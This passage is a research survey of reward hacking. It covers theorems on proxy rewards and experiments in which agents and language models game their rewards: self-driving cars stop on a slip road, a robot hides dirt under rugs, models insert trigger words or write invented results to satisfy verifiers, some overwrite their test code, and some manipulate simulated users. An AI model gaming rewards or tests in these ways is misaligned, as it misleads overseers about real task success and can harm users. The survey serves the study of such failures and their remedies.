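Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. If the agent can hold every omitted attribute constant, raising the proxy raises the true value, but this requires protecting things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, a person can keep changing the proxy to cover whatever matters most at the margin. When the town spends 8 million on roads and 2 million on parks, a little extra money is worth four times as much in parks, so the person would switch the proxy to parks. They prove that each such change raises the true value if the agent does not waste resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person intervenes. The person needs to know which attributes currently matter most, but doesn't need to write down the whole true reward.

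### Means rewarded as ends

A proxy that rewards everything the designer values can still fail if it also rewards a step towards the goal. In the example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* described in the opening section, an agent stays in an intermediate state forever. The paper also proves that a very slight mistake of this kind can produce the worst possible outcome.

Its environment has three states. The agent waits in an ordinary state, moves to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, reaches a goal with a reward of $M$, and then returns to the ordinary state. Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and $M$ is 100. A full cycle then takes an average of 102 steps and earns 99 points, or 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the proxy is correct except in the intermediate state, where it gives +1 instead of −1. Staying in that state forever earns 1 point per step from the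 proxy, compared with 0.99 for completing the cycle. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore never goes to the goal, and its true average reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

To measure how far a proxy $\hat r$ confuses means with ends, the paper compares it with a mixture of the true reward $r$ and the *value* $V_*$ of each state, which is the reward that the best policy can expect from there on, relative to its long-run average:

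$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

The constants $c > 0$ and $k$ only change the scale. In the example with 100 steps of waiting, $\beta$ is about 0.02, so the proxy is 98% true reward. By the theorem, for any fixed amount of mixing in this environment, however small, the best policy under the proxy gets the worst possible true average once the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

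This failure is odd because the proxy is almost the true reward and errs by encouraging real progress. The environment makes that error dangerous, because the best state is hard to revisit and a state that leads to it is easy to stay in.

The same paper proves that a common method of learning rewards can cause the confusion. The method shows people pairs of short behaviours and assumes people choose between them according to the reward collected so far. If people actually choose according to where each behaviour is likely to lead, then with unlimited comparisons of single moves the method learns $V_*$, up to a constant. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder that leads towards a key and stayed on the top rung.

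### How much a safe reward would have to contain

Most reward hacking on record has been harmless or fixable. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when it would be catastrophic. They compare two agents that know nothing about what people want. One also knows nothing about its environment, like an untrained humanoid robot that falls over and lies there. The other understands its environment perfectly and maximises an arbitrary reward, which could make the world unrecognisable. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold chosen between these two agents' results, so under their definition the danger comes from competence.

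They then calculate how much information about the true reward $r^*$ a fixed proxy $\hat r$ must contain for a perfectly informed agent to stay above the threshold:

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*;\hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big)$$

The left side is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. $V^\dagger$ is the safety threshold, and $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the average and spread of the true reward from maximising an arbitrary reward function. The KL term measures how far apart two coin-flip probabilities are, so it grows as maximising an arbitrary reward function becomes less likely to turn out well. The number $p$ is a capable agent's highest chance of bringing about any one outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. If $p$ is small, the outcomes the designer approved may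 be out of the agent's reach, so the proxy has to identify many acceptable alternatives.

With illustrative values of 0.5 for the threshold, 0.01 for $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and one in a billion for $p$, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, which would fit in a 300-megabyte file. But a person who says which of two outcomes is better conveys at most one bit, so providing that much information through comparisons alone would take more than two billion answers. Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for an agent that maintains a company's software, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the proxy might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. These estimates are rough, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

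It depends even more on the assumption that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that we would learn nothing about other outcomes from learning that one is terrible. Human preferences are much more regular than this. Someone who objects to a blackout in one city almost certainly objects to a blackout in the next, and a single sentence can rule out both. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share the same reward, but it still treats different groups as independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement would remain enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. They leave open other kinds of generalisation, which a designer would rely on.

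Their last theorem is more encouraging. It covers an agent that maximises the proxy less hard, with a penalty for departing from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the true reward. For any information budget, however small, there is some proxy within the budget and some level of optimisation pressure with which the agent does better than those uninformed policies. The theorem doesn't identify the proxy or the level of pressure.

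### Staying close to familiar behaviour

To turn this idea into a usable rule, we need to know something about how the proxy relates to the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the idea that a designer pictures some ordinary range of behaviour and picks a reward that tracks the goal within it. In a traffic simulator, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive roughly as people do. It fails when self-driving cars block the slip roads onto a motorway, because traffic on the motorway stays fast while everyone else waits.

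Laidlaw and colleagues call the ordinary behaviour the *base policy*. A proxy is *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of $r > 0$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. This definition is more forgiving than Skalse and colleagues' because it counts only losses relative to the base policy, not missed opportunities.

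They prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ are the changes in true and proxy return when the agent switches from the base policy to a new one. Each is measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies are from the base policy's, and is zero if they are the same. If the base policy spends 1% of its time in some situation and the new policy spends all its time there, $\chi^2$ is at least 99.

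The bound comes from splitting the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a part unrelated to it. An increase in proxy return might come entirely from the unrelated part, but the agent can exploit that part only by changing what it visits. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the proxy return by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2$ is 2, the true return must have risen by at least 0.19 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true return may have fallen.

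Since the designer can't maximise the true reward directly, Laidlaw and colleagues propose maximising the bound. Leaving out constants, the agent's objective becomes

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where $\tilde R$ is the proxy and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is its standard deviation under the base policy. A weaker correlation therefore calls for a heavier penalty. This differs from the KL penalty in OpenAI's text experiments, which compares the probabilities of actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step remained close to the base policy in its actions, but over time it took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on visits catches this drift. For a chatbot that gives a single response, the two ways of comparing policies come to the same thing.

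In the traffic simulator, the median true reward was −2,280 for the base policy, −57,380 for a policy trained on the proxy alone, and −1,150 for one trained with the penalty on visits to states and actions. The penalty strength behind the last figure was the one that gave the best results on the true reward, which a designer would not normally have.

The guarantee requires a value for $r$, and the new policy must not visit anything that the base policy never visits. It also doesn't ensure an improvement, since an agent that copies the base policy satisfies it without raising the true reward. If the bound is above zero, though, the designer knows that the true reward has risen.

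Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make the caution explicit. Their agent considers every possible true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and it maximises its return under the worst of them. With the proxy rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, they find that the true return improves by at least

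$$r\,J(\pi,\tilde R) - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - J(\pi,\tilde R)^2}$$

standard deviations. In the example with a correlation of 0.8 and $\chi^2$ of 2, this gives 0.20 instead of 0.19. The gain is small there, but because the formula describes the exact worst case, no other guarantee based on the same information can be stronger.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose the correlation. They tried several values in each simulator and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for diabetes. The correlation also does not constrain the reward in situations that the base policy never visits, so the worst-case reward there can be arbitrarily bad. When trained policies visited such situations, Liu and colleagues excluded those runs from the worst-case score and reported their frequency separately.

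Another version is for designers who know more about the true reward. It assumes this reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as commuting time and acceleration, with unknown weights. This assumption rules out many implausible worst cases. But this version lost much of its advantage when the test used features missing from the training list, so a designer who forgets something valuable faces the omission problem again.

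### Stopping before the proxy misleads

Another way to limit optimisation is to stop it early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same space of visit counts as Skalse and colleagues, but they measure how much two rewards disagree by the angle between their directions in that space, after discarding the part of each reward that no policy can affect. An angle of zero means that the rewards rank all policies identically.

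The angle between the proxy and true rewards explains why the true reward often rises before it falls. An agent that starts with a random policy can change its visit counts in any direction, so it moves straight towards higher proxy reward. If the angle is less than 90 degrees, this also raises the true reward. But visit counts cannot go below zero, and time spent in one place isn't available for another, so the agent eventually reaches a boundary. It can then only move along the boundary in a direction that still raises the proxy. Each boundary turns it further from its original course, and the true reward may begin to fall.

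This leads to a stopping rule for a designer who knows that the angle is at most $\theta$. Training should stop when the proxy return gained per unit of change in visit counts falls below $\sin\theta$ times its initial rate. For an angle of 30 degrees, $\sin\theta$ is 0.5, so training stops when the rate falls below half its initial value. Training past this point would lower the return under at least one possible true reward within 30 degrees of the proxy.

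Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on small, randomly generated environments, with proxies made by blending the true reward with an unrelated one. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The rule prevented every such fall, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. This loss occurs because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any candidate for the true reward would fall, even if most would still rise. It therefore suits tasks in which avoiding a fall matters more than maximising the true reward.

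The rule depends on the angle, much as the penalty depends on the correlation. If the designer overestimates the angle, training stops sooner than necessary, but the guarantee still holds. Underestimating it removes the guarantee, and in the worst case the agent does as badly as it would have without early stopping. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle by having experts judge a sample of behaviour, which is practical only if the experts can recognise what the designer wants in situations where the proxy goes wrong.

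### Tasks that no reward can express

All these results compare a proxy with a true reward, but some tasks have no true reward of the usual kind. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove that for some tasks, no Markov reward makes every acceptable policy optimal and every unacceptable one suboptimal.

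*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) includes an example with two states and two actions, in which a policy is acceptable only if it chooses a different action in each state. Suppose a robot must paint one door red and another blue, in either order. Its state tells it which door it is painting but not what colour it used before. Red earns a reward of $R_1$ at the first door and $R_2$ at the second, and blue earns $B_1$ and $B_2$. The acceptable policies earn $R_1 + B_2$ and $B_1 + R_2$, and the unacceptable ones earn $R_1 + R_2$ and $B_1 + B_2$. Both pairs have the same sum, so if the acceptable policies earn equal amounts, at least one unacceptable policy earns as much as they do.

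In this case the designer can add the colour of the first door to the state and reward a mismatch. A careful designer can often find such a repair, but it changes what the agent has to observe and remember. The result also applies only when a designer wants to accept several behaviours and reject others that combine parts of them, or wants to rank all behaviours in a particular order. Skalse and colleagues note that earlier work showed a reward can make any single desired behaviour optimal.

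### What the theorems leave open

A hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues point out that their definition is symmetric between the proxy and the true reward, so a proxy counts as hackable if some strange behaviour earns little proxy reward and a great deal of true reward. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. Training is very unlikely to produce such behaviour, so the fact that it is possible is no reason to distrust the proxy. They suggest that future definitions should weigh each pair of policies by how likely it is to arise in training, or ignore differences below a certain size.

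In experiments by Karwowski and colleagues, the true reward fell from its peak in fewer than one case in five, even though, under the hackability theorem, every non-trivial proxy that ranked policies differently from the true reward was hackable. The environments were small and random, so this rate is weak evidence of how often such drops happen in tasks that people care about. Researchers have also measured them in more realistic simulators and with learned reward models, where the training algorithm and the environment determine which behaviours an agent finds.

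The assumption that a true reward exists is harder to test. Every theorem about hacking here assumes there is a fact about which of two behaviours the designer would prefer, even if nobody can write it down. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make this explicit in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They attribute a designer's uncertainty about the reward to limited time and effort, and assume that with enough time a person could specify their preferences in full.

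A designer's preferences may not define a single true reward. The designer may never have considered a situation, may judge it differently on different days, or may belong to a team whose members disagree. OpenAI's raters, for instance, preferred summaries with copying that the researchers had not wanted. To calculate a correlation or an angle between the proxy and the true reward in that case, someone would first have to decide whose judgement the true reward represents.

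## Experiments in simulators and training runs where the intended objective is known

The theorems show when a harmful policy exists, but not whether a learning algorithm will find it. Researchers test this by writing two reward functions for the same task. The agent trains on one, the proxy. The other represents the true reward, and the researchers use it only to score the agent's behavior.

These experiments can establish cause and effect. If the researchers change only the proxy, or only the size of the agent, and repeat the run enough times to rule out chance, any difference in the true reward comes from that change. The experiments cannot show how often designers accidentally leave gaps between the proxy and the intended task, because in most of them the researchers created the gap on purpose. The researchers also choose what counts as the true reward, and readers may disagree with their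 choice.

### Larger agents and nine flawed rewards

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) defines nine proxy rewards for agents in four simulators. The agents drove cars in traffic, set social-distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. Some proxies were *misweighted*, meaning they measured the right things but gave one of them too little weight. Others had an *ontological* fault because they measured something other than what the designer cared about, such as speed instead of journey time. One had a fault of *scope* because it measured speed only near a junction.

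Pan and colleagues then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size. It fell for three of the four ontological faults, one of the four misweightings and the single fault of scope. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that measuring the wrong thing does more damage than giving the right things the wrong weights.

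One of the sudden falls occurred in the blocked slip road example from the previous section, where the proxy was average speed and the goal was short journeys. The agent observed the position and speed of its self-driving cars and their neighbours, and set the acceleration of each car it controlled. Small networks learned to merge their cars onto the motorway, which slowed traffic there slightly, while larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged them.

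A hypothetical example shows how stopping a car on the slip road can raise the average speed but lengthen the average journey. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one on the slip road, each with a kilometre to travel. If the car on the slip road merges, all 21 cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the average journey takes 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 travel at 22 metres per second, and the average speed, including the stopped car, rises to about 21. But if the stopped car is still waiting after 300 seconds, the average journey is already about 58 seconds.

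Pan and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on this proxy and had one author label their behaviour. Of the 23 networks with a clear label, 7 were problematic. Their example of acceptable driving came from a network with only a single hidden layer of four units. Because behaviour changed suddenly as network size increased, tests on smaller networks would have given little warning, so the team tried to build automatic detectors.

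Two of the five failures depend heavily on what we assume the designer wanted. In the pandemic simulator, the larger network imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, and kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It lost true reward because the true reward included the political cost of acting early, which the proxy omitted. Some health officials would have preferred its policy. In the diabetes simulator, the proxy was the risk to the patient's health, and the true reward was the cost of treatment, with insulin at \$0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at \$1,350, the price of about 4,200 units. The larger network reduced the risk but used so much insulin that its treatment cost more overall. A patient who could afford that treatment might still prefer it.

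In the other four cases, larger networks did no harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they scored more points by passing checkpoints. Some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it survived without playing. The other Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement. Larger networks didn't lower the true reward in that case, but longer training first raised it and then lowered it.

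Pan and colleagues tried two more ways of making agents more capable. Finer control over acceleration left the traffic agent's proxy reward about the same but lowered its true reward. More testing for infections, which gave the pandemic agent better information, lowered its true reward slightly. They tried each in only one simulator, so the evidence about network size is by far the strongest.

The motorway proxy was also unusually bad, the only one they measured whose correlation with the true reward was negative. But the true reward also fell for some proxies with a clearly positive correlation, even when they measured the correlation on the trained agent's own behaviour. It did not fall where the correlation was very high. This fits the bound that Laidlaw and colleagues later proved, in which a weaker correlation allows a larger fall in the true reward.

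Later work found that larger language models can exploit a flawed reward more or less than smaller ones, depending on the task. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. Half of the users gave high ratings to answers that served them badly, for example by encouraging someone to start smoking. A separate model scored how far each trained model exploited these users compared with the others. When the models played a life coach, larger ones exploited users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation. When they played a general assistant, larger ones exploited users more, both when giving advice (+0.81) and when answering political questions (+0.72).

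In the life-coach setting, larger models mostly earned high ratings with safe answers. The proxy allowed harmful behaviour but didn't require it, and premise 4 of the argument fails when the intended behaviour earns just as much. Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to details such as the role in the prompt and whether the model had to infer which users were easy to please. Their models are small and several generations old, so the directions of the effects may not hold for current systems. Still, the result counts against any general rule that more capable agents exploit a flawed reward more.

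### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

Most simulators are too complicated for anyone to say exactly how the proxy and true rewards differ. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built one where the difference can be stated exactly. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells. Four cells contain dirt, and another contains a bin. The robot can pick up one unit of dirt at a time and drop it in the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. The proxy reward is the number of cells that look clean to a cheap sensor. The true reward is 1 point for each unit of dirt that reaches the bin.

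The sensor reads 20 at the start and 24 when no dirt is visible. Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random maps. One covered all the dirt and got a reading of 24.0 and a true reward of 0. The other took dirt to the bin and averaged a reading of 23.9 and a true reward of 3.6, so the readings barely distinguished the two policies. Picking up dirt raises the reading at once, and delivering it adds nothing. Covering dirt raises the reading just as much and takes one action.

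Osei then trained a deep Q-network, a standard learning algorithm, on the sensor's reading for 500 practice runs on one map. The trained robot reached a reading of 23 without delivering anything. It covered two units of dirt. The third point must have come from a unit it picked up and kept, although Osei's totals for this run include only the two covered units.

Osei measured the gap by counting a penalty of 1 each time the robot covered dirt, and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt at the end.

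| What happens to a unit of dirt | Rise in sensor reading | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Covered with a rug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picked up and kept | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delivered to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In every row, the rise in the reading equals the true reward plus the cost. Writing $P$, $T$ and $C$ for the totals over a whole run gives the identity

$$P = T + C$$

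If a mechanism kept the robot's cost from ever exceeding $K$, the true reward would be at least $P - K$. Osei did not train a robot with such a limit. A robot that does nothing would also satisfy the guarantee, because all its totals would be zero.

As a remedy, Osei subtracted twice the cost from the training reward. The new robot covered no dirt and delivered two of the four units, but it picked up a third and was still carrying it at the end. One of the two exploits therefore remained, although the paper describes the final policy as free of both.

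Osei emphasises that the robot never receives the true reward in training. But the identity implies that

$$P - 2C = T - C$$

so, apart from discounting and a shaping bonus that doesn't change the best policy, the robot was training on the true reward with an extra penalty. To write the cost, Osei had to know every way of fooling the sensor, and a designer who knows that much can usually write a better reward in the first place.

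The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. The second robot trained for 800 runs instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from recordings of honest cleaning. The recordings were important, because when new data overwrote them in an earlier version, the robot's true reward slipped back towards the first robot's level. Without a run that used the recordings but not the penalty, we can't say how much the penalty contributed.

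### Small grid tasks for language models

In 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small tasks for testing reinforcement learning agents. In some tasks, the agent receives a visible reward, and a hidden score records whether it did what the designers intended. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the grids into text and gave them to language models. Their prompts listed the available actions but did not mention the goal or the reward.

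Çağatan and Zhao first tested large models without further training. In a boat race, the boat earns reward for crossing arrows on the track in the right direction, and a hidden score measures its progress around the circuit. GPT-5-mini ended up moving back and forth over one arrow. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps and got a hidden score of 48, close to the maximum. Missing instructions explain some of the low scores. When another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, was told to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

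The training experiments give clearer evidence about the effect of reward. Çağatan and Zhao trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. Before training, all four scored near the bottom on both the visible reward and the hidden score, with no comparable gap between the two measures. After training on the boat race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0. They had learned to go back and forth over an arrow.

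Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned a visible reward of about 24 in the grid by completing laps, so going back and forth earned no more than racing. OpenAI's boat, by contrast, scored more by circling than people did by racing. The grid's reward did not rule out going back and forth, and the models being trained found that strategy first. Çağatan and Zhao report that these models never tried a full lap during training, so the algorithm had no full laps to reinforce.

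In a second task, a short path crosses a forbidden square. Crossing it always lowers the hidden score, but it lowers the visible reward only when a supervisor is present. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25, but the researchers cut its runs short because of their cost. On these rounded figures, the gap is 15 points for both models, although the paper describes it as narrower for the larger one.

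Training raised the hidden score, the true reward in this task, because the models also learned to reach the goal, but it also widened the gap between the proxy reward and the true reward. This would not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which requires the true reward to fall below its starting value. A designer who cared about the forbidden square would still want to know about the wider gap.

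Several attempts to fix the problem failed. Çağatan and Zhao gave credit to individual steps instead of whole runs, prompted the models to explore, and showed them their last 10 moves instead of 2. They also added a bonus for varied output, which had no effect when small and made the models incoherent when large.

Two further tasks were a useful comparison because their visible reward was the intended one. In one, the models learned to cope with moved obstacles. In the other, they had to cross an island without stepping into water, but the smaller models learned to walk straight into it. Each step subtracted a point and the water ended the run, so walking into the water early scored better than wandering. Reaching the goal still scored highest, and the largest model learned to reach it in one of its runs. Like the robot arm that held its brick and never stacked it, the smaller models earned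 less reward than they could have.

### Random errors and wrong meanings

Developers often train language models on mathematics and programming with rewards from a verifier. The model writes several answers to each problem, the verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely. Verifiers sometimes reward a wrong answer (a *false positive*) or reject a correct one (a *false negative*).

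If these errors are random, the reward keeps its meaning. Suppose a verifier accepts correct answers with probability $a$ and wrong answers with probability $b$, regardless of anything else about them. Let $r^*$ be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then

$$b + (a-b)\,r^*$$

With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$, correct answers earn 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.4. The verifier makes many mistakes, but correct answers still earn more on average. Swapping the two probabilities would reverse the ranking, as happened when OpenAI's code flipped a sign.

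Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this affects learning. In a simplified model of training, they show that the probability $p$ of a wrong answer changes at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{a-b}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ is the spread of the rewards. Everything on the right except $a-b$ is positive, so its sign decides whether the model improves. Its size affects only the speed, and given enough time, a model with a noisy verifier should end up as accurate as one with a perfect verifier. Experiments on Python programming tasks showed learning change direction where $a = b$, as predicted.

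Noise in the reward can lower accuracy when training is finite. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and sometimes reversed the rewards for a whole group of answers. At a 20% reversal rate, the final score stayed within 1 percentage point of the score with a clean reward. The loss was about 2 points at 30% and much larger at 40% and above. These estimates are uncertain. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

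At a rate of 10%, reversing a whole group's rewards had almost no effect on the final score, while reversing them one answer at a time lowered it by about 2 points and reversing single test results lowered it by about 3. These results come from only two runs each. Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, and they note that their experiments do not represent a verifier that consistently makes the same mistakes.

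In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced such blind spots. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task whose answers a program can always check, and gave the training verifier different faults. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 500 new questions. Before training, the models answered 20.6% and 16.2% correctly.

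| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

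Random errors and rejected formats mostly delayed learning, although OLMo3-7B ended 13.5 points lower when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers. The blind spots that accepted wrong answers did much more harm. When the trigger was "Certainly", the models put the word at the start of an otherwise ordinary solution. Soon nearly every answer earned the reward, so the reward no longer distinguished between answers and accuracy stopped rising. When the trigger was "python", the models wrote code-like text followed by an invented result. This replaced the arithmetic they had been able to do, and accuracy collapsed.

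The three patterns held across three repeated runs and in a model with 32 billion parameters. The verifier's initial error rate did not predict them. "Python" caused the worst result, even though it was so rare at first that the verifier made few mistakes. Accepting near misses only above or only below the correct answer, which halved the accepted range, also reduced the initial error rate but made the trained models worse.

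Egashira and colleagues trained models on dozens of three-word triggers to find out what separates a plateau from a collapse. The outcome depended on how often the model already used the phrase and on whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Rewarding "to the result", which was common in correct solutions, led to a plateau at 68%. Rewarding "reason step by", which was just as common but appeared in worse answers, led the model to repeat its instructions and score 2%.

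A blind spot also has to be rewarded often enough for models to exploit it. When the verifier accepted the trigger "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and at 50% the models ignored the trigger. This may be because a model that has learned arithmetic earns the reward on roughly 85% to 95% of problems, which is more than the trigger earns at those rates but less than it earns when it is always accepted. The model also has to find the trigger. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" learned as well as it did with a perfect verifier.

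Using a perfect verifier for one step in 10 made the plateaus temporary, but preventing the collapse required using it for half of the steps. Even then, the models usually kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

### Test suites with gaps that nobody planted

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, used faults that already existed in MBPP, a public collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 tests per problem, which reject many programs that pass the original ones. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the problems, rewarding some copies with the original tests and others with the added tests. Everything else stayed the same, with five runs of 400 steps for each reward. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, recording the planned analysis before collecting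 the data.

The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points. On new problems, however, the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower than the models trained on the added tests. The upper limit of the estimate was 0.75 points, half the loss that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable. Zhang scored both groups with the added tests, which if anything favoured the models trained on such tests.

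Zhang also checked all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the original tests but failed the added ones. About 48% were actually wrong, with an interval from 36% to 61%. The stricter verifier rejected the others for reasons such as faulty added tests or time limits. The share of wrong programs had been 69% under the first set of rules for the check, and it fell as Zhang found more faults in the added tests.

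The share of reward going to wrong programs did not grow during training. The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program before training, and on the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different. Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the model already made rather than teaching it to exploit the tests. The share also did not grow in preregistered 800-step runs with two other models, though for one of them the experiment would probably have missed a rise of four points.

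Egashira and colleagues' triggers worked on every problem, so a model could learn one habit and always earn the reward. The gaps in MBPP's tests differ from problem to problem, and a wrong program that passes one problem's tests usually fails the next problem's. This may explain why a permanent fault ruined one model and barely affected another, but the two studies also used different tasks and models. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might find a general way to exploit weak tests, such as detecting which inputs the tests use.

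Other faulty verifiers did reward a general habit that models could learn. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that whether a model can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one study, a logic checker was meant to reward finding a general rule but checked only the answers for individual cases. Models learned to list those answers, and their true performance stopped improving after about 250 steps. In another study, models could overwrite the program that tested their code, but only two of the eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to do so.

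Gupta and Joshi also report an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software bugs. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests. Faults in deployed tests are therefore common, but the audit didn't measure how often models would find such fixes during ordinary training. The evidence about training is also narrow. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

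## Why designers and automatic checks miss the mismatch

In most of those experiments, the researchers could check the agent against a true reward. In practice, a designer usually has only the proxy reward, a trained agent to watch and some idea of what the task is for. All of these can seem fine even when the proxy ranks behaviours in the wrong order.

### How a wrong reward passes for a right one

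Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) note in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers tend to think of specific training situations and make sure the reward leads to the right behaviour in those. The proxy therefore matches the designer's intent in the situations they checked. But a self-driving car, for example, will eventually meet a situation that nobody considered and the earlier checks didn't cover.

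Testing the reward in situations that look difficult may not be enough. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) simulated a designer who revised a driving reward after testing it in each of a series of environments. A method that actively chose the environments led to better rewards than a rule of thumb that picked the hardest-looking ones. In one environment, a nearly empty road with two other vehicles, the reward led the car to crash.

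Next, the designer trains the car and watches a graph of its reward. The graph plots the proxy, so if the agent finds an exploit, the line goes up just as it would for a real improvement. Developers who train language models on human judgements have a similar problem. They watch the training loss, a measure of error, which keeps falling while a run is hacking its reward. *EvalStop*, a scheduling method for shared computers, instead ends a run when its score on a separate evaluation has fallen several times in a row. In a simulation that mixed healthy and hacking runs, it caught 99% of the hacking runs, and 98% of the runs it flagged were hacking. This works only if the evaluation score falls when hacking begins. If the evaluation omits the same things as the proxy, its score keeps rising along with the reward.

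Automatic checks test only the conditions that someone has stated. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reward that counts progress towards the destination but not passenger comfort. A car can accelerate and brake harshly without losing any of this reward. To find the omission, someone has to ride in the car or imagine riding in it.

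An agent can also change its behaviour abruptly as it becomes more capable, as happened in the traffic simulator Pan and colleagues used, so approving a reward after watching a weaker agent is risky.

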